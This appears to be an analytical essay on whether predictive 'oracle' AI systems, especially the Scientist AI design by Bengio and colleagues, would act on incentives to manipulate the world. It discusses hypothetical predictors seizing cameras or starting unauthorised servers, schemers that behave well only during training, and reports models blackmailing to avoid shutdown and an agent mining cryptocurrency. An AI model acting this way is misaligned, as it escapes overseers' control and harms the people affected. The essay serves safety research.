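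Even scientific research needs some planning. Bengio and colleagues want a separate generator to suggest the experiments that would tell scientists the most about competing theories. They note that the generator might favour experiments that tamper with the source of the information. They would exclude these and describe a hypothetical world in which the AI's own computations cannot be tampered with.

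The ministry could also put limits in the question, such as asking for a plan that costs at most £10 million, uses only the existing staff and lets any future government stop the work. These limits would rule out the second malaria plan, and the best permitted plan would probably have a lower chance of success. This works well for modest goals, where a decent plan is good enough. As the goal gets more ambitious, the best plan gains more from whatever the ministry forgot to rule out.

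### Six queries compared

The table rates six queries for hardness, openness and checkability. Checkability is how easily someone can establish the right score without relying on the system or a reader's opinion. The malaria plan is the most worrying, because extra resources would improve it, many versions would score about equally well, and nobody could check it for years.

| Query | Hardness | Openness | Checkability |
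|---|---|---|---|
| Is 2^61 − 1 a prime number? | Low: a standard test takes a computer a fraction of a second | Low: only "yes" is right | High: anyone can run the test again |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean | High: it took 167 years, and then weeks of work with an AI | High: any valid proof earns full marks | High: a program can check every step |
| How likely is this bank to fail within a year? | Medium: analysis helps until the data run out | Low if the forecast stays private, higher if publishing it could start a run | Medium: the outcome is clear after a year, but one outcome says little about a probability |
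| If 7 is even, how likely is rain tomorrow? | None: no calculation would improve the answer | Total: every probability fits | None: there is no right answer to compare it with |
| Write an essay on whether zoos should exist | Low: extra calculation soon stops helping | High: good essays can take either side | Low: the mark depends on the reader |
| Plan how to rid a region of malaria in ten years | High: the plan depends on many uncertain events | High: many different plans have similar chances | Low: the result takes ten years, and nobody sees how the other plans would have done |

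## Whether a trained system would act on these incentives

An objective can reward stealing computing power even if no system trained on it ever does so. Training may give the system no chance to learn to steal, or may leave it with goals that have little to do with its score. Much of the disagreement about oracles is therefore about what kind of system training produces.

### From small choices to large ones

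A 2022 forum post argues that a capable enough predictor would probably act on its incentives. The writer worries about consequentialists, which are systems that choose actions by how much they expect them to advance an objective and don't rule out any way of advancing it. If such a system had to predict what a camera would show, its best plan would be to seize the camera, feed it a blank picture and stop anyone from interfering.

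Developers normally train predictors on past data, and they can avoid acting on any prediction until training is over. Under these conditions, manipulating people or breaking into computers never improves a prediction during training, so it is hard to see how a predictor would learn to do either. The writer replies that the danger comes from general ability. Long before a predictor could break into anything, it makes thousands of small decisions a second about which parts of its input to attend to, which calculations to do first, and whether to keep thinking or answer. Training has shaped all of these decisions to improve its predictions. If the predictor later becomes able to take over more hardware, the natural extension of this habit is to do so to improve its predictions further.

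The writer offers this as a default assumption and accepts that a general predictor doesn't have to be a consequentialist. The step from attention to hardware is weak. Evolution shaped the human heartbeat to keep people alive, but a heart has no means of looking for other ways to do it. Similarly, training can give a network excellent habits of attention without any representation of what those habits are for. The argument is stronger for a system that explicitly plans its own thinking, because such a system already compares ways of improving an answer. Nobody knows which prediction tasks require such planning. One suggestion is that developers can train a network directly to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, but predicting what an intelligent agent will do next seems to need more than that.

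### What gradient descent removes

A commenter on the post objected that predictors don't come about this way. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its error. If part of the network makes today's forecast slightly worse to make tomorrow's easier, today's error goes up and the next adjustment weakens that part. Tomorrow's gain doesn't offset this, because training doesn't count it in today's error.

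The commenter also had a more formal version. Let E(f, g) be the expected error of forecast g in the world that results when people read forecast f. A designer who wanted to encourage manipulation would minimise E(f, f). For the troubled bank from earlier, that favours the forecast of failure over the calm one. But if developers retrain a predictor on data from a world that its forecasts have already shaped, they compare it with other forecasts *in that same world*. What matters is then

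E(f, f) − the smallest possible E(f, g).

This is zero for both forecasts, because each is the best available once people have read it. A predictor no longer gains anything by causing a run, but training wouldn't correct one that was already doing so.

The writer objected that the difference is also zero if the predictor makes the world so random that no forecast beats a guess, and that it could fall below zero if the predictor got more computing power than the alternatives had. The commenter answered that a nearly random world still contains some pattern, and that training would reward finding the pattern over adding to the randomness. On computing power, the commenter said that the alternatives should have the same amount in the comparison. This last answer seems too quick, because it makes the comparison fair in theory, but a real training run rewards whatever produced the better answer.

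The writer's main reply was about systems that behave differently once people start using them. While such a system is weak, it can do no better than predict honestly. Once it understands its situation, it predicts honestly until it can safely do something else. Its behaviour during training is the same as a harmless predictor's, so training does not favour either one.

The commenter pointed out that a perfect training score is also compatible with a predictor that crashes after training, or one that then shows everyone a picture of a paperclip. We therefore need some reason to expect the scheming predictor in particular. A system that was only beginning to plan would also sometimes misjudge whether it was still in training, act too early and lose accuracy. It would be easier for gradient descent to remove the planning than to make the system reliably hide it.

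As the commenter says, the rejoinder shows only that such a system is possible. But the paperclip comparison isn't quite fair, because planning helps with hard questions and code for showing paperclips never helps with a prediction. Training therefore favors developing much of what a schemer would need.

### Help that costs no accuracy

The gradient argument counts against a system that gives up accuracy now for a later benefit, which a single-query objective doesn't reward anyway. The objective does reward behavior that helps with the present answer, and gradient descent reinforces that behavior.

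Suppose a model trained like DeepSeek-R1-Zero can also run commands, and that in eight of its 16 attempts at a problem it starts extra servers without permission. Six of those eight attempts are right, compared with four of the other eight. The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48, so the attempts with extra servers have an average advantage of +0.26 and the others −0.26. Training then strengthens whatever led the model to start the servers. If the developers notice and give the eight attempts with extra servers no points, the advantage of those attempts becomes −0.58 and training weakens that tendency.

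The commenter's point about clumsy early attempts still applies here. In the earlier model with a cap of 20 units, using two units to try to get more computing power was worthwhile only if the attempt had at least an 18 per cent chance of working. Training would discourage such attempts in a system that succeeded 5 per cent of the time. But a system that had become good at breaking into computers for another reason, such as practice on security puzzles, might start above the threshold.

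A predictor that learns only from stored data in single forward passes never has a chance to start a server during training, so training neither strengthens nor weakens a habit of doing so. Whether it would start one if it later had the chance depends on how far its other habits generalize, which is the question the 2022 post raised. This predictor is much safer than the model with commands, but there is no guarantee that it wouldn't start a server.

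### Goals from imitation

A trained system may also pursue things that its score never rewarded. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. (Several of the Scientist AI's designers work at LawZero.) Explicit agency is visible in the system's design, as when a program keeps prompting a model to act until a task is done.

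LawZero traces implicit agency to two stages of training. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of people who have goals and don't want to die. Reinforcement learning then makes it behave more like a single agent with a strategy. On this account, a model might resist shutdown because people would, even if surviving added nothing to its score, so a single-query objective gives no protection against such resistance.

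Most of the evidence comes from artificial situations. In one Anthropic experiment that LawZero describes, several models controlled a fictional company's email and resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown, but Claude stopped when its instructions put ethical principles first. The agent ROME mined cryptocurrency outside any such test. These cases show that unplanned goals can appear, but they don't establish which stage of training causes them.

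### Training on a fixed record

The Scientist AI's designers try to remove both sources. Their Predictor doesn't start from an existing language model or learn to imitate people, and its training is consequence-invariant, meaning that it doesn't depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers.

Besides rewards for good outcomes, Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting a predictor by how accurate its forecasts prove after people read them. Suppose developers train five predictors on the same data, let the public use each for a month, and keep the one with the lowest error. If one of them tends to forecast bank failures, and its forecasts cause runs that make the banks fail, it may well have the lowest error. The developers will then have selected for causing runs, even though no predictor had that goal. Developers may record what happened after people read a forecast and include it in the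 data for a later training run, but they can't use it to judge the present Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition and illustrate it with a number that moves one step up or down at each turn. The chance of a step up equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor with a secret preference for 5 could therefore steer the number there by forecasting 75 per cent whenever it was below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above.

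If up and down were swapped throughout this world, nothing in the past would distinguish the mirror image from the original, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them alike. If it forecasts 75 per cent for "up" at +3, it must forecast 25 per cent at −3. Steering to +5 would require 75 per cent at both, so the condition rules it out. The condition doesn't rule out steering to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues don't work that out for realistic cases. They require the *training process* to respect the symmetries, since an imperfect Predictor can still make lopsided errors, and they accept that it is hard to check from a system's behaviour whether its training met this requirement.

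The Predictor's lack of memory between queries makes long schemes harder, but it would not prevent a system from seeking more computing power for the query it is already answering.

For that case, the rules about tools matter more. Bengio and colleagues allow searches and calculations only if they reduce error on the current query and don't train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its measure of success should be accuracy. But this creates the same incentive that made extra servers worthwhile in the example above, so the component would have an incentive to rent a faster machine if one of its tools allowed it. The outside code would have to prevent this with a fixed list of tools and a compute budget.

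### What a hidden agenda would cost

The 2025 account of the design gives two further reasons to doubt that a hidden agenda would survive. One comes from the prior, the set of beliefs the system starts with before it sees any data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves the theory's starting probability, so a hidden agenda that adds ten bits makes the theory 2^10 = 1,024 times less probable. Adding twenty bits makes it about a million times less probable.

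Evidence can outweigh this. If a theory correctly predicts ten events with certainty and its rival gives each a probability of one half, the theory gains the same factor of 1,024. So the argument works only if the agenda doesn't help explain the data. A larger gap is that the prior applies to theories about the world, while the agenda we should worry about would be in the weights of the neural network that approximates the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this. They argue that the ideal posterior can describe malicious agents without being one, and that a malicious process hidden in the network would depart from that ideal. They therefore need a separate argument about the network.

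The other reason is that computing power is scarce. The network never has enough to answer every query exactly, so any computing power it uses on a takeover plan makes its predictions worse somewhere else, and training penalises that. This is a good argument against constant plotting. It is weaker against an agenda that stays inactive until a rare situation arises, because that uses some of the network's capacity but hardly any calculation during training. It doesn't apply to getting more computing power for the present query, which scarcity makes more valuable, if anything.

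### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the guardrail's code asks the Predictor how likely some harm, which the designers specify, would be with the answer and without it. The code then compares the log-odds, where a probability p has log-odds of

ln(p / (1 − p)),

and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold.

Suppose the risk is 1 per cent if the system stays silent and 2 per cent if it answers. Answering raises the log-odds by 0.70, from −4.60 to −3.89, so with a threshold of 0.5 the code withholds the answer. Using log-odds makes the check more sensitive to a given increase when the risk is small. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent, also one percentage point, adds only 0.04 to the log-odds.

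Small rises can accumulate. If ten answers each add 0.4, every one passes the check, but together they add 4 and raise a risk from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check for this in each use, and suggest dividing a total allowance among the answers.

The guardrail gets its estimates from a Predictor. In the version analysed in the 2026 argument, this is the same Predictor whose answers the guardrail checks. If that Predictor underestimates the harm from its own answers, the guardrail fails to catch the harmful ones. The guardrail's reliability therefore depends largely on how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

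### A limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the ideal posterior, which has no preferences about outcomes. Real training falls short of this, and Bengio and colleagues ask how often the resulting Predictors would be dangerous. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit the designers have chosen. They also group all possible Predictors into loss bands, each containing Predictors with about the same training error.

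Imagine drawing Predictors at random, before any training, and keeping only those that fall in one particular band. Some fraction of them would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. Training may then raise the fraction within a band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it does so. The result is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If one in a billion Predictors is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

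After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't exceed that bound, however training distributes Predictors among them. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

Their argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. If this takes 100 wrong safety judgements for each user, and one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, then the fraction making all 10,000 is

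(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and assumes the errors are independent. But a Predictor with one mistaken belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, might make all 10,000 errors because of it. The fraction would then be nearer to one in 100. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic mistake should be rare because it would conflict with much of the other evidence, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

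The argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. Training gives no direct reward for causing harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if something that does affect training, such as the slope or curvature of the error, happened to correlate with danger.

The 2022 argument about small choices gives a reason to doubt that R_shell is small. If high accuracy on hard questions usually requires a consequentialist, then consequentialists will be common in the most accurate bands, even among Predictors drawn at random. In a discussion of the 2025 proposal, one commenter described drawing a network's weights at random until its error was low, and doubted that anyone would think this safer than gradient descent. R_shell measures how dangerous that procedure would be in the worst band. Bengio and colleagues can answer that a consequentialist would still have to make the right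 errors on many safety queries, but a capable one might be more likely to do so than a Predictor whose mistakes are random.

The table separates what they prove from what they argue or assume.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof, from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is tiny for serious harms | Argument from the number of errors that must fit together |
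| C_bad is small | Argument from the lack of any training signal for causing harm |
| The prior and the data favour no particular outcome | Assumption, which excludes deliberate tampering |
| The guardrail would keep total risk acceptable if it used the ideal posterior | Assumption, to check for each use |

Researchers could refute the claim about R_shell by searching one narrow loss band and finding many dangerous Predictors, which would show that the fraction isn't tiny. Finding none would prove little, because a search can easily miss something that occurs once in a million cases. The 2026 paper reports no such experiments. It also describes what preparing the training data must achieve, but doesn't give a complete method.

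### Harm from a single answer

Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. An oracle that answers one question may do harm with far fewer or smaller errors. The next table uses their figure of one Predictor in 100 for each error, assuming that errors are independent and that training multiplies the dangerous fraction by 1,000.

| Errors needed | Fraction that make them all | Limit after training |
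|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The limit gives no protection against a harm that takes only one ordinary error. If a "yes" from the Predictor installs a faulty software patch on a million computers, the harm requires no coordination. Even a small error may be enough if the true risk is just above the guardrail's threshold.

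One such error would also have almost no effect on training. Suppose the training loss is the average squared error over a million equally weighted queries, and the Predictor reports no risk where the right figure is 40 per cent. This adds 0.16 to the error on that query but only 0.00000016 to the average. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety queries a substantial share of the weight, which helps correct errors across the group but does little to correct an error on any one query.

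The other half of their case still holds for a single answer. Training never rewards the Predictor for installing a faulty patch, so a wrong "yes" would be a mistake, not a strategy. The argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, however much damage they do. Where a single answer could be disastrous, the operators would have to rely on human review and on excluding harmful options from the permitted answers.

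### Agents and non-agents

Critics on a forum liked the 2025 proposal's direction but thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The proposal contrasts a goal-directed chess program with a classifier, but one critic pointed out that a classifier can rate chess moves by quality. If we call its top-rated output a "move" instead of a "classification", it plays chess, although nothing inside it has changed.

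The critic also doubted that a powerful system could form theories about the whole world without forming any about itself. A system that predicts deceptive people has to understand deception, and it might apply that knowledge to its own situation. It could also have a consistent influence without a hidden goal, since systematic errors in its model of the world could push events in one direction for a long time.

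A defender of the proposal replied that agency comes in degrees and depends on training. At one extreme is a system trained on a company's share price, which takes many actions a second over several years. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are less agentic because their tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the outside world. A predictor whose score depends directly on its outputs is at the other extreme, and the defender thought it much less likely to become a dangerous agent. The critic agreed that agency is a spectrum, but expected the safeguards to fail against a system far more capable than people.

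Another participant raised a practical problem with the safer kind of training. If it needs more computing power to reach the same ability, developers who need that ability will use more, and the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency they had avoided. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

The most useful test from the exchange is whether a system's outputs depend on what people will do with them. An agent pursuing some result will change its answer if people are going to respond differently, whereas an oracle that reports what is true will not, leaving aside forecasts that affect their own outcome. Suppose a program has always played the classifier's top-rated chess move, and somebody changes it to play the lowest-rated one. A system choosing its outputs to win would reverse its ratings, but the classifier would keep rating moves accurately and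 lose nearly every game.

The critic is right that the classifier and the program together play to win, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. But the classifier alone passes the test because of how developers trained it. If they kept training it on the results of games under the new rule, it would soon learn to give the best moves the lowest ratings.
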